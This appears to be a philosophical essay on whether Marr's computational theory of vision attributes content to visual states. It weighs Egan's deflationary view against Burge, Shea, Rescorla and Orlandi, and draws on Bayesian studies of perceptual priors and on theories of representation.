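Egan argues that Marr's constraints are not an exception, even though his theory builds the assumption that objects are rigid into the visual system itself. On her view, the system contains this assumption only in the sense that it gives correct results if objects are rigid. The same mechanism could exist where objects were not rigid, though animals that relied on it there would probably not survive long.

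On Egan's view, the environment helps determine a state's content, but it only helps theorists find the state itself, which could have had a different content or none. This makes it puzzling that Marr mentions contents so often. Egan's explanation is that they belong to his presentation of the theory, not to the theory itself.

### Marr's formula for the retina

A diagram in Marr's *Vision* shows a slice through the retina below the formula ∇²G ∗ I, which stands for applying Marr and Hildreth's filter to the image, I. Marr wrote that, from a computational point of view, the formula was "a precise specification of what the retina does". He knew the retina also does other things, such as convert light into nerve signals, but he accepted a description of its computation that mentions no mugs, shadows or rims. Egan takes this as evidence that the top level of Marr's theory is mathematical.

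She also points to the elements of the primal sketch, which Marr called blobs, bars, edges and terminations. The processes that group these elements respond to their position, length, width and orientation, regardless of what produced them. This is weaker evidence than the formula. Marr called the primal sketch a rich description of an image, so its elements could still represent features of the image.

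Egan changed her mind about how to read Marr on this point. In 1992 she wrote that he nowhere attributed wide content to these structures, and that correlating with features of the image was not enough for them to represent those features. By 1999 she held that Marr assigned a structure distal content if it reliably correlated with something in the world, and otherwise took it to represent a feature of the image, as with zero-crossings. On this later reading, Marr attributes content throughout his book, but Egan still denied that these contents determine which states he was describing.

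A formula for the retina also doesn't prove that every stage of vision has one, and Marr gave no formula for some parts of his theory. Egan thinks he used contents in those parts as temporary labels for states he could not yet describe formally. She argues that a computational theory must assume that a formal description exists, because otherwise nobody could program the process. That seems right, but it concerns what a finished theory would contain rather than what Marr wrote.

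Egan also has an argument that does not depend on Marr's wording. She imagines moving a woman whose vision Marr's theory describes correctly to a world where, on Burge's account, her visual states would have different contents. If those contents were part of the theory, the theory would stop being true of her, even though her visual system worked exactly as before. Burge could answer that the move would not change the contents, at least at first, because he thinks they depend on her history. But Egan could make the same argument about a duplicate who had always lived there. Burge would then have to say that the same theory of how the visual system works is true of both women, but that a complete theory of vision would attribute different contents to their visual states. That position is not absurd, so the argument does not refute him.

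### Maxwell's tubes of liquid

Physicists also explain their theories in terms that are not part of those theories. James Clerk Maxwell represented Michael Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. People already understood how liquids behave, and the laws for the liquid had the same form as the laws for the lines of force. A reader could learn a lot from the comparison without believing that magnets are surrounded by tubes of liquid. Egan thinks that describing a visual state as representing an edge helps readers of Marr in much the same way.

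Egan acknowledges a limit to the comparison. Maxwell's original questions weren't about how liquid flows through tubes, so he could have dropped the tubes and still answered them. But people ask vision scientists how we see the shapes of things, and seeing a shape already involves representing the world. For Egan, the most important function of content is to connect the mathematics with such questions, and this function has no counterpart in physics.

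### Explaining success without content

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the version of this position in her 2025 book. On her view, a complete computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, the algorithms and structures it uses, and how neural tissue realizes them. It also includes an ecological component, made up of general facts about the organism's normal environment, such as which features of the world its internal states reliably correlate with. She calls all of this the theory proper. Contents such as "there is an edge" are a gloss, meaning an informal description that serves some purpose of the theorist's.

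Suppose a woman reaches for the white mug on the dark table. According to the theory proper, cells in her visual system compute how sharply the intensity changes across the image, sharp changes in her surroundings usually occur at object boundaries, and later processes use the results to guide her hand. Egan holds that these facts are enough to explain why she grasps the mug. If we add that the cells represent a rim, we can call their activity accurate when a rim causes it and mistaken when a shadow does. This is convenient, but on Egan's view it does not add to the explanation.

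Egan does allow one kind of content into the theory. If a system computes a function, its inputs represent the numbers that go into the function and its outputs represent the results. When a person reaches for an object, for example, the motor system subtracts one vector from another, so its states represent the two vectors and their difference. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan describes this mathematical content as a trivial consequence of saying which function the system computes. Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that Egan compares it to measurement. We use the number seven to describe an object with a mass of seven grams, but the object has no special relationship with the number. Orlandi therefore wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all.

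In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff doubts that the visual system even computes the function, because Marr's formula assumes a smooth, noise-free image and requires a calculation over an infinite area, which no neurons could perform. Physicists likewise use the ideal gas law without believing that real molecules exert no forces on one another. Egan answers that the formula can be approximately true of the retina, and that by Kirchhoff's standard even pocket calculators don't add. Approximate truth seems enough for her purposes, since few sciences offer more.

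### The frog and the fly

Egan treats content as a gloss mainly because she thinks the facts about an organism and its environment do not settle what its states represent. The standard example is a state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. In the frog's normal surroundings, this state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Each is a possible content, and when the frog has made a mistake depends on which one the state represents.

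| What sets off the tongue | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| An edible beetle | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| A lead pellet | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |

Watching the frog does not show which of the three it represents, because it snaps at all of them. According to Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, philosophers who think biological function fixes content have at various times proposed all three. Orlandi gives a recent example of this kind of disagreement, about toads. Karen Neander thinks the toad's state represents a moving thing shaped like a worm, while Nicholas Shea thinks it represents a nutritious flying object.

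Egan thinks both contents are defensible, and that the right one to use depends on what the theorist wants to explain. A theorist explaining the frog's place in its environment will probably choose "fly". For explaining how the frog's visual mechanism works, "small dark moving thing" may be better, and a theorist interested in how the mechanism keeps the frog alive may prefer "food". Even "fly" is not quite definite, since whenever there is a fly there is also an undetached part of a fly. Egan says we ignore the possibility that the frog represents the part because our language has a common word for flies.

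The environment limits the possible contents of a state, and the theorist's purpose selects one of them. Egan would not let anyone interpret a state as representing the Dow Jones index unless the state tracked the market. If a duplicate of the frog lived where all the small dark moving things were beetles, no purpose would justify saying that its state represented a fly.

Shea denies that purposes have any role. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he says we should ask what caused the frog's behaviour to persist. The frog shot out its tongue where there was a fly, ate the fly and survived. The fly's being black did not help the frog survive. We could mention the colour in an explanation only if we added that most little black things in the area are flies. Similarly, the volume of everyday objects may go with their mass, but it is the mass that tips the scales.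 Shea concludes that the state represents a fly or a flying nutritious object, and admits that it may be unclear which. He also admits that real nervous systems usually use such an early signal for several things, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, proposes a different way to keep the theorist's interests out of content. The proposal limits a state's content to what the rest of the brain can extract from it. The presence of flies may make a toad more likely to get a meal, but the toad's brain may be able to extract only the presence of little black dots. The same state could therefore have different contents under Shea's test and Heemskerk's, although neither test is defined in terms of anyone's interests.

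This helps Egan, because someone still has to choose between the tests. Shea prefers his own because he thinks it picks out the facts that make representation so common and so useful in explaining behaviour. But perhaps nobody needs to choose. A person has both a height and a weight, and a doctor's purpose determines which one she measures but not its value. The frog's state might likewise have one content that explains its survival and another that explains its processing. Scientists' purposes would then affect which content they mentioned, but not which contents the state had. Egan's examples of scientific practice fit this view about as well as they fit her own.

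Orlandi also finds the argument from the frog unpersuasive. If we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends entirely on our interests. This is correct, but Egan can accept the second point, since she thinks correlations with the environment also help determine content.

### Does Marr's top level need content?

In *A Clearer Vision* (1997), Lawrence Shapiro argued that Egan had mistaken the goals of Marr's middle level, the algorithm, for the goals of the whole theory. He thinks top-level explanations refer to both content and the environment. Marr's example of the cash register gives him some support, because the register's workings do not reveal the rules of shopping.

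Egan accepts that vision scientists describe the task of vision in terms of the environment, for example as providing information about the shapes and positions of objects. But she denies that the states that carry out the task must be classified in the same terms. Christopher Peacocke had objected that a computational theory that refers only to states without content cannot explain facts that involve content, such as how people come to represent anything. Egan finds it odd to require content in the explanation, because anyone who wants a scientific account of representation should want to explain it by something more basic, just as physicists explain heat without saying that individual molecules are hot.

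Her reply shows that a theory of vision could explain seeing without using content at every level. It doesn't show that Marr's theory does this, and his top level seems to be partly about what vision is for.

Morton objected that the top level must mention the normal causes of visual states, because otherwise it could not explain why vision succeeds. In 1992 Egan thought that a computational theory could explain an organism's success only if supplemented with assumptions about the normal environment. She now includes those assumptions in the theory proper, in its ecological component, so she can agree with Morton that the theory has to mention normal causes. They still disagree about whether the theory thereby attributes content.

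The change weakens another of Egan's arguments, which is that theorists want their theories to hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply. The correlations in the ecological component would not hold in all those environments either. If a correlation can belong to the theory proper without holding everywhere, a content can't be excluded merely because it doesn't apply everywhere. Egan therefore needs the argument from the frog, that content depends on the theorist's purposes.

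### Barometers and face cells

Egan often says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. Orlandi thinks this begs the question. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure with a small sealed metal box, can also serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. If we classify instruments by what they measure, these are different instruments, even if their parts are the same. A state of the auditory system might take part in the same computation as a state of the visual system, but they are the same kind of state only if we classify states by the computations they take part in.

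Orlandi is right that Egan cannot simply assume this, but Egan does argue for it. She says that narrower classifications lead to more general theories. If scientists found creatures on a distant planet who behaved just as we do, many would want to look for internal states that we shared with them, however different our surroundings. But Egan admits that generality is not the only aim of science. Her argument gives scientists a reason to classify some states by computation, but it does not show that they should never classify states by content.

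Heemskerk claims that some neuroscientists do classify by content. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao studied macaque brain cells that respond to faces. They marked features such as the hairline and eyes on photographs of 200 faces, and used the results to describe any face with 50 numbers. Half of the numbers were for shape, meaning how the marked points were arranged, and half were for appearance, such as skin texture and colour. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. A cell's location in the brain did not reliably show which kind it was.

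Both kinds of cell compute a dot product, which means they multiply each number describing a face by the cell's sensitivity to it and add the results. Suppose a face had only two numbers, 4 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell with sensitivities (1, 0) would give (4 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 4, and one with sensitivities (0, 1) would give (4 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 3. Heemskerk argues that since both cells compute a dot product, only their contents distinguish them.

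But the cells turn the same face into different numbers, so in a more specific sense they compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and objects that nothing in the mathematics determines a cell's sensitivities, which researchers learn from its responses to faces. Researchers do learn them that way, but the sensitivities themselves may depend only on how the cell is connected. Egan could classify the cells by their sensitivities and put the claim that one of the numbers corresponds to shape in the ecological component.

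Heemskerk also argues that a change in the cells' content would change how the system works. The example is a world where faces are flat but each gives off its own sound, and the cells that used to respond to shape respond to sound instead. The receptors that supply the cells would have to detect sound, so the system would already be physically different. Egan thinks content could change without any change inside the system, and this is not an example of that.

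### Finding the vehicles

Egan is a realist about vehicles, since she thinks the brain really contains the structures that carry contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this does not fit well with her view of content. Brains are full of signals, and nothing about a signal marks it as a vehicle. Experimenters provisionally take a signal to represent whatever measured feature it correlates with, and they may revise both the content and the vehicle as they learn more. They might first take the vehicle to be a single cell's firing rate, and later the timing of its signals or the activity of a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies think content is too important in this process to be left out of the theory.

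Egan agrees that a provisional content can help scientists find a vehicle. A researcher might suppose that certain cells represent edges, use that idea to discover exactly what they respond to, and then revise the content. But helping her find the vehicle doesn't make content an essential property of it. Mace and Roskies themselves allow that a finished theory might describe what the neural tissue does in purely causal terms, although they think that considering only the finished theory would misrepresent the science.

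Mace and Roskies would have a stronger case if even a complete causal description of the brain left open whether a vehicle was the activity of one cell or of a thousand, and only an assignment of content could settle the matter. Then, if content depended on the theorist's purposes, so would the vehicle, and Egan could not be a realist about vehicles but not about content. Shagrir sees a similar threat to her realism about computation, because he thinks content helps to determine which computation a system performs. Neither Mace and Roskies nor Egan shows whether a complete causal description would be enough to identify the vehicles.

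### Choosing which correlations matter

A reader of Egan's summary on the Brains Blog objected that the ecological component depends on an interpretation from the start. A frog's state correlates with many things, including flies, shadows and the time of year. To decide which of these correlations belong in the theory, a scientist seems to need some idea of what the state represents. Egan replied that the scientist starts with an ability she wants to explain, such as catching prey, and looks for features of the environment that correlate with its successful use. The scientist can then test hypotheses about which features the state tracks without first deciding what it represents.

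The reader answered that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, since a chemist could describe the same events without mentioning prey. Egan granted that scientists describe the ability in terms of representation before they have a theory, but said it does not follow that their explanation uses those terms. She is right, because a scientist can set out to explain how frogs recognise flies and end up with an explanation that mentions only light, nerves and muscles.

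The objection is more damaging to her claim that correlations are enough to explain success. They may explain why the frog's tongue so often reaches a fly, but as Shea points out, they can't explain why reaching a fly counts as success and reaching a pellet does not. Egan takes that standard from the scientist's description of the ability. Shea looks for it in the causes that made the behaviour persist, so on his account the flies that fed earlier frogs help determine when a frog today makes a mistake.

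## What measured visual assumptions show about the two readings

Marr treated natural constraints such as rigidity as fixed assumptions. Since the 1990s, many vision scientists have treated such assumptions as matters of degree and have found ways to measure how strongly a person's visual system relies on them. In some cases they can also measure how often an assumption is true in the world. Comparing the two measurements shows, for at least one feature of a visual state, whether the environment fixes that feature or is only evidence about it.

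### A bump or a dent

These scientists use Bayesian models, which have three main parts. The prior is the probability that the visual system gives to each possible scene before an image arrives. The likelihood is the probability of getting that image from a given scene. The posterior is the probability of each scene once the image has arrived:

P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image)

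Suppose a woman sees a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump with light coming from above or a dent with light coming from below. Her visual system treats bumps and dents as equally common, and gives light from above a probability of 0.8. Because images are noisy, the likelihood of a bright top is 0.9 for the two scenes that ought to produce one and 0.1 for the two that ought not to. (The numbers are invented.)

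| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.50, the probability of the image, and dividing each product by 0.50 gives the posterior. The two bump cases together have a probability of 0.74, so she sees a bump. If she turned the disc upside down, the same calculation would give 0.74 for a dent. If light from above and below had been equally likely in her prior, the probability of a bump would have been 0.5 with the disc either way up.

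The prior belongs to her visual system, and she may know nothing about it. It need not match the facts. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, draws a comparison with someone who thinks a coin is fair when its real chance of landing heads is 0.3. If the woman walks into a cellar where the lamps stand on the floor, her visual system may still favour light from above, and she will mistake dents for bumps.

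### Horizontal and vertical lines

In 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli published an experiment that recovered people's priors for the orientation of lines. Five observers, including Girshick and Landy, looked at two clusters of about 37 small striped patches for less than a second. They judged whether the patches on the right were, on average, turned clockwise or anticlockwise from those on the left. The patches in some clusters all had the same orientation, while in others the orientations varied with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees, which made the average harder to judge.

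A prior has more influence when the evidence is poor. If someone's visual system has a prior favouring vertical lines, a cluster of patches that leans 20 degrees from vertical on average should look more upright when the patches vary in orientation than when they are all the same. Comparing a variable cluster with a uniform one reveals this bias. When two clusters are equally variable, the prior affects both in the same way, so comparing them shows only how precise the person's judgements are.

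The variable clusters looked closer to horizontal or vertical, whichever was nearer. The difference reached 12 degrees at some angles but disappeared at horizontal, vertical and the exact diagonals. The researchers then looked for the prior with which a Bayesian model, as precise as the observer, would reproduce the observer's answers. Each observer's prior peaked at horizontal and vertical.

To measure the environment separately, the researchers had a computer find the main orientation in small regions of 653 photographs of natural scenes, and counted how often each orientation occurred. Horizontal and vertical were again the most common, and the peaks and troughs were about the same size as those in the observers' priors. When the researchers replaced the recovered prior in the model with the distribution from the photographs, the model predicted the observers' pooled answers even better.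 The recovered priors could not have such sharp peaks because the researchers had required them to be smooth. With a flat prior, which favors no orientation, the model predicted either no bias or a small one in the wrong direction.

This is a close match, but five people is a small sample, and the recovered curve is a prior only if observers combine evidence roughly as the model does. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* instead uses how precisely people and their visual cortex distinguish orientations. It found that both patterns of precision resembled the distribution of orientations in photographs. But it infers a prior from precision by assuming that the brain devotes more of its resources to the orientations it expects most, so it tests that assumption and the prior together.

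The observers' priors also seemed to match photographs of natural scenes better than photographs of buildings or mixed scenes, although the observers presumably spent much of their time among buildings. Girshick and her colleagues suggested that the priors might have adapted over a very long time.

### Touching the discs

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tried to change people's prior assumption about where light comes from. They first showed people shaded discs at various angles and asked which looked like bumps, which revealed the light direction each person assumed. Then they let people touch the discs while looking at them. The discs that felt like bumps were those that would have been bumps if the light had come from 30 degrees to one side of the assumed direction. Afterwards people again judged the discs by sight alone.

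The assumed direction had shifted only slightly, although touch had indicated a light source 30 degrees away. The shift also affected a task outside the training, in which people judged how light or dark a surface was. *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004) concludes that people constantly adapt their priors as they interact with their surroundings.

In a later experiment, reported in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, people trained for a few hours with red light from roughly overhead and green light from a different direction. Their assumed direction for green light shifted by 10 degrees, while their assumed direction for red light stayed roughly the same. *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010) extended the training to feedback from vision as well as touch.

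Other results suggest caution. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* used similar training but tested people with a search for a shaded disc among others. The training changed their assumption that objects bulge outwards but not their assumption that light comes from above. In *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, touch strongly affected how people saw a surface's slant, but the effect did not last, so touch probably didn't change a prior.

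*Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* raises doubts about whether people have a single prior for the direction of light. When people judged shape, they assumed that the light came from above and somewhat to the left. When they judged lightness, they assumed that it came from almost directly overhead. People who assumed that the light came from further left than average in one task were no more likely to do so in the other. These results are hard to reconcile with the natural explanation of why the touch training carried over, which was that both tasks use the same assumption.

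### How strong the assumption is

A prior's strength is how much probability it gives to one possibility rather than another, such as 0.8 for light from above. The environment does not fix this quantity. Girshick and her colleagues recovered their observers' priors without using the photographs, and the priors could have differed from the distribution in the photographs. A physical duplicate of an observer would give the same answers to the same displays, so the method would recover the same curve wherever the duplicate had lived.

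Priors sometimes differ from the environment. Sunlight does not generally come from the left, but *Where is the light?* (2009) also found that people tend to expect light from above and to the left. It found that the details vary from one person to another, though these people presumably live under much the same sky. Statistics about the environment are therefore evidence of a prior's strength, much as a trip to the tropics is evidence of malaria. They are good evidence because a visual system adapted to its surroundings will usually have a prior that roughly matches them.

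Scientists sometimes lack this evidence. Experiments suggest that people's visual systems assume things move slowly, which explains why a faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one. But according to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, checking this assumption against the environment is hard, because motion on the retina also depends on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes. Theorists therefore had evidence for the assumption before they had good measurements of the environment.

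The environment does help to cause priors. *Visual perception and natural illumination*, a review by Murray and Adams (2019), reports that the assumption that light comes from above appears by seven months of age and continues to develop until at least age ten. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes experiments on kittens raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens later behaved as if they could not see lines at right angles to the familiar ones, and many cells in their visual cortex responded most strongly to lines in the familiar orientation. As with the rewired ferrets, these effects came about through changes in the brain.

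Burge can accept all this, because his claim is about what visual states represent, not how much probability they assign to it. That distinction is harder to draw if the probabilities are part of what a state represents. Gross contrasts this view, which he finds in Shea's work, with one on which the probabilities belong to the attitude that goes with the state. On the first view, a prior might represent that light comes from above 80 per cent of the time. On the second, it would represent only that light comes from above, and the 0.8 would be the visual system's degree of confidence. Even on the first view, the actual frequency of overhead light can't by itself fix the figure that the prior represents, or the prior could never be wrong about it.

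### What the assumption is about

Girshick and her colleagues described the priors they recovered as priors about orientation because they had varied orientation. But a line has one orientation in the world and another on the retina. Their observers kept their heads upright, so the two varied together, and the curve for each prior would look the same whichever kind of orientation it was about. The researchers said their model was limited to orientation on the retina, and that a full model would need to include the three-dimensional scene.

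Tilting people's heads can show whether a visual assumption follows the retina or gravity. Earlier experiments found that people's greater precision with horizontal and vertical lines follows the retina, not gravity. In *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018) used a robot arm to hold seven men at various angles while they judged shaded discs. The direction the men treated as "above" depended partly on their bodies' orientation relative to gravity. Results like these help theorists decide which property of the world or the image an assumption corresponds to.

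The visual system may merely treat discs with bright tops as bumps, without assuming anything about light. In the simplest version of the task, this hypothesis predicts the same answers as the hypothesis about light. The effect of touch training on lightness judgements supports the hypothesis about light, because a rule about bumps would not obviously affect how dark a surface looks. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, gives another reason to favour it. A real lamp in the room affected the shapes people saw in a picture even when its light couldn't reach the picture, which a rule about bright tops would not explain.

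These experiments help to choose between contents, but they don't show what makes the chosen content the right one. An internalist like Segal can argue that the experiments show how the rest of the visual system uses the state, which is an internal matter. Burge can reply that such states have normally responded to light. As with the two teams of psychologists, the two readings could differ only over a duplicate living among different things. The experimenters would recover the same curve from the duplicate, but they would still have to decide how to label the graph's horizontal axis.

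### Rescorla on what makes a prior the prior it is

Rescorla argues that Bayesian theories individuate mental states by what they represent. His main example is a model of how people track their position as they move. People often overshoot their target, and the model explains this by a prior that favours slow speeds, which leads them to underestimate how fast they are moving and therefore how far they have gone. The explanation depends on the prior being about speed.

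The mathematics alone does not settle that. The same graph could describe a prior that favoured small sizes or short distances. The graph also depends on the units. A speed of 10 metres per second is about 32.8 feet per second, so a scientist who switched from metres to feet would need a different curve for the same prior. Rescorla concludes that the curve is only a tool for describing a mental state, and that the state's identity and its power to explain anything come from the speeds it represents.

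This directly challenges Egan, who thinks a computational theory classifies states by the mathematical function they help to compute. In a reply Rescorla quotes, she says his argument is like thinking that anyone who says a device adds must also say it uses base 10. She has a point about units. Ten metres per second is twice five metres per second, and the ratio is the same if both speeds are given in feet, so a mathematical description could keep only what is common to all the units. But that description still wouldn't distinguish speed from size. Egan would put that difference in the ecological component of the theory, as a fact about what the states correlate with. Rescorla would answer that the model explains errors, and that a state has to represent a speed to be wrong about it.

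Rescorla is probably right that Bayesian scientists identify the states they describe by their contents, since they currently have no other way to pick out a prior. That supports Burge's premise that vision science individuates some states by their contents, but not his claim that those contents depend on the environment. Segal could still say that two duplicates share a prior because they share a narrow content.

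### Orlandi on seeing with fewer representations

*The Innocent Eye* (2014) defends what Orlandi calls the Embedded View, which gives the environment a larger part in explaining vision and representations a smaller one. Rescorla's review explains the view by comparison with an optical smoke detector. The detector works because its makers designed it around the fact that smoke deflects light, but we don't need to suppose that it represents this fact. Similarly, on Orlandi's view, the visual system developed in a world where light usually comes from above, and its wiring suits that world without representing it.

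Orlandi argues in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* that Bayesian models also need statistics about natural scenes to explain how the visual system settles on one interpretation. Orlandi takes the so-called inferences in these models to be biased processes that operate on states without content. On this view, the result of seeing, such as an experience of a bump, represents the world, but nothing between the retina and that result does.

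Orlandi's main argument is that theorists explain the prior for overhead light by the fact that light usually comes from overhead, so they might as well use that fact to explain perception directly. Rescorla replies that a physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it, and the force by the masses of other bodies, without making the force irrelevant. The intermediate step matters for the woman in the cellar, because the light there comes from below and only something inside her can explain why she still sees bumps. But Orlandi can say that her wiring explains this, and that the usual direction of light helped to shape it.

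The Embedded View concerns how many of the states involved in seeing have content, and what explains how they work. It emphasises the environment but is not a version of the constitutive reading, since someone could agree with Orlandi that the environment shaped the wiring and still hold that the brain alone fixes the content of the resulting experience.

The orientation study gives Orlandi some support. Girshick and her colleagues simulated a population of visual cells in which, as in real visual cortex, more cells preferred horizontal and vertical lines, and those cells were more selective. The simulation estimated an orientation by averaging the cells' preferred orientations, weighted by how strongly each cell responded. This produced biases much like the observers', although no part of the simulation stored a prior for other parts to use. Rescorla can call this implicit encoding, since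 he doesn't claim that the brain lists its probabilities one by one. But if any wiring that produces the right biases implicitly encodes a prior, he and Orlandi no longer disagree about much.

Rescorla's best evidence is that priors change. He argues that if people have a prior for the direction of light, we can understand why training with a different direction should alter what they see. Orlandi says that the training rewires the visual system, but doesn't explain why it produces that wiring rather than another. Ned Block, who also doubts that the brain represents priors, answered that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change in one. Rescorla accepts that this is possible but wants to see a model that does it.

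The touch experiment is a less persuasive case for Rescorla because touch gave people feedback on their errors, and he allows that a system can learn from rewards to act as if it were making Bayesian inferences. A better case is a 2011 experiment by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer. People travelled a certain distance in virtual reality and then tried to travel the same distance again. In each session the distances came from a short, medium or long range. People's estimates were biased towards the session's average, although they got no feedback after a few practice trials. Rescorla's explanation is that they kept updating a prior for distance. A simpler mechanism might just keep a running average, but a state that tracks the average distance, and can get it wrong, already looks a lot like a representation.

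Further experiments could favour either side. If training with shape changed a person's assumed light direction by the same amount in judging shape, judging lightness and searching for discs, that would suggest that all three tasks use a single state that represents the direction of light. If each task needed its own training, separate adjustments to the wiring would be a better explanation. The results so far are mixed, and Murray and Adams report that vision scientists have no standard model of how the visual system represents lighting. Some models imply that the visual system doesn't represent lighting at all for certain purposes.

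Another useful test is whether priors and likelihoods can change independently. Rescorla cites a 2009 study by Ulrik Beierholm, Steven Quartz and Ladan Shams in which the likelihood changed and the prior stayed the same. We would expect this if the brain stores the two separately and combines them when an image arrives. A network without these separate parts would support Orlandi's view if it adapted as people do, including to new combinations of conditions.

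## What could fix content, and when evidence and fact coincide

Vision scientists decide what a prior is about by looking at what it responds to and how the visual system uses it. A theory of content has to explain which of these facts, if any, make their answer correct. The main theories appeal to a state's present causes, its history, its structure or its role inside the system, and they differ on which environment matters.

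A twin case that Ludwig devised makes them easier to compare. A simple creature lives on a straight track and finds food wherever lightning strikes. It has one light detector and two sound detectors, and whichever sound detector fires first shows the direction of the lightning. The interval I between the light and the sound depends on how far away the lightning is. In this world, both the speed of sound and the distance a given amount of energy will carry the creature are proportional to the density ρ of the medium. If the c's are constants, then

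speed of sound: V = c₁ρ

distance to the food: D = c₂IV = c₁c₂Iρ

energy the creature spends: E = c₃I

distance it travels: T = c₄Eρ = c₃c₄Iρ

So if c₁c₂ = c₃c₄, the creature reaches its food whatever the density. Suppose both products are 10 and the interval is 2 seconds. At a density of 1, the food is 20 metres away and the creature travels 20 metres. A duplicate in a medium twice as dense goes into the same state, uses the same amount of energy and travels 40 metres to food that is 40 metres away.

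Ludwig thinks it is implausible that anything so simple has a mind, and he doubts that anyone can construct a similar case for creatures as complex as people. But if the creature's state does represent a distance, we can ask whether, on each theory, the state represents the same distance in both places.

### Present causes

Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it, and informational theories that it represents whatever it correlates with. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that informational theories rely mainly on correlations in the current environment. On these theories, one creature's state represents 20 metres and its duplicate's represents 40 metres.

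Theories of this kind have trouble explaining mistakes, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Suppose that out of every 100 times a man is in a certain mental state, a dog causes it 90 times, a horse in poor light 8 times and a goat twice. The state is then a 90 per cent reliable sign of a dog, a 98 per cent reliable sign of a dog or a horse, and a 100 per cent reliable sign of a dog, a horse or a goat. If it represents whatever it indicates most reliably, it represents "dog, horse or goat", and the man is not mistaken even when he is looking at a horse or a goat.

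The state probably correlates even better with the pattern of light on his retina, so the theory also needs a reason to say that he sees animals rather than patterns of light. Theorists often answer that only causes in normal conditions count, but they must then say what makes conditions normal.

### History

Teleological theories answer that question by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive. Ruth Millikan applies the same idea to signals, such as the dance of a honeybee that has found nectar. The direction and length of the dance vary with the nectar's location, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. On Millikan's theory, a dance represents nectar in a certain place because bees that followed similar dances in the past found food when there was nectar there. The dance is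 wrong if a farmer has mown the flowers since the bee visited them.

On Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on what its users need. On Karen Neander's, it depends on what the mechanism that produces the signal evolved to respond to, which is why she thinks a toad represents a worm-like shape and not food. For both, the relevant environment is the one in which the system evolved or learned. Ludwig's two creatures therefore represent different distances if their ancestors evolved in different media. If someone moved a creature from the thin medium to the dense one yesterday, its state would still represent 20 metres. That would be wrong by 20 metres, but the creature would still reach its food.

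That is an odd mistake. An internalist could say that the state represented only that there was food as far away as a certain effort would carry the creature, and never a number of metres. This content would be true in both media, much like the broader contents Segal proposed for Sebastian and his duplicate.

Nicholas Shea's theory relies on functions too, but they need not come from evolution. A system can acquire a function if it reliably produces some result in varied conditions, and does so because that result helped it survive or because it learned from feedback. Its internal states get their contents from the correlations or structural matches that explain how it produces the result.

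### Structure and internal role

A diagram of a railway line represents the stations partly because the order of the dots matches the order of the stations. Structural theories say that internal states can represent things in the same way. But the diagram also matches every other line with the same number of stations, and a list of the same number of kings. The states of Ludwig's creature match distances in both media, but they also match weights and prices. If structure alone fixed content, the duplicates would share their contents, but each would have far too many. Theorists therefore usually need causes or uses to determine which domain the states represent.

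The same difficulty affects a recent claim about AI. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that as AI models improve, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that a match between two models' patterns of similarity cannot show why a state in either model represents one thing and not another. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental matches, and that much of the reported similarity between models disappeared when they corrected for this.

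Other theories appeal only to a state's role in the system's own processing. If someone infers "it's cold and it's wet" from "it's cold" and "it's wet", and infers each of those from the combination, that seems enough for her to mean "and", whatever the weather. It is harder to see how inferences alone could make a thought be about mugs. Morton's imaginary mechanism, for example, had the same internal role whether it worked out distances or slopes. Chalmers says that theorists increasingly combine the approaches, because correlations seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy.

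A fact that helps to fix content on one theory may be only evidence on another. One example is how often changes in brightness coincide with object boundaries in the places where people now live. On an informational theory, this correlation is part of what makes a visual state represent a boundary. On Millikan's theory, it is only evidence about the conditions in which vision evolved. If internal role alone fixes content, the correlation can at most suggest what role the state plays.

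| Account | What fixes content | What is only evidence | Duplicates in different environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present causes** | What normally causes the state, or correlates with it, now | The system's ancestry and design | Contents differ if the normal causes differ |
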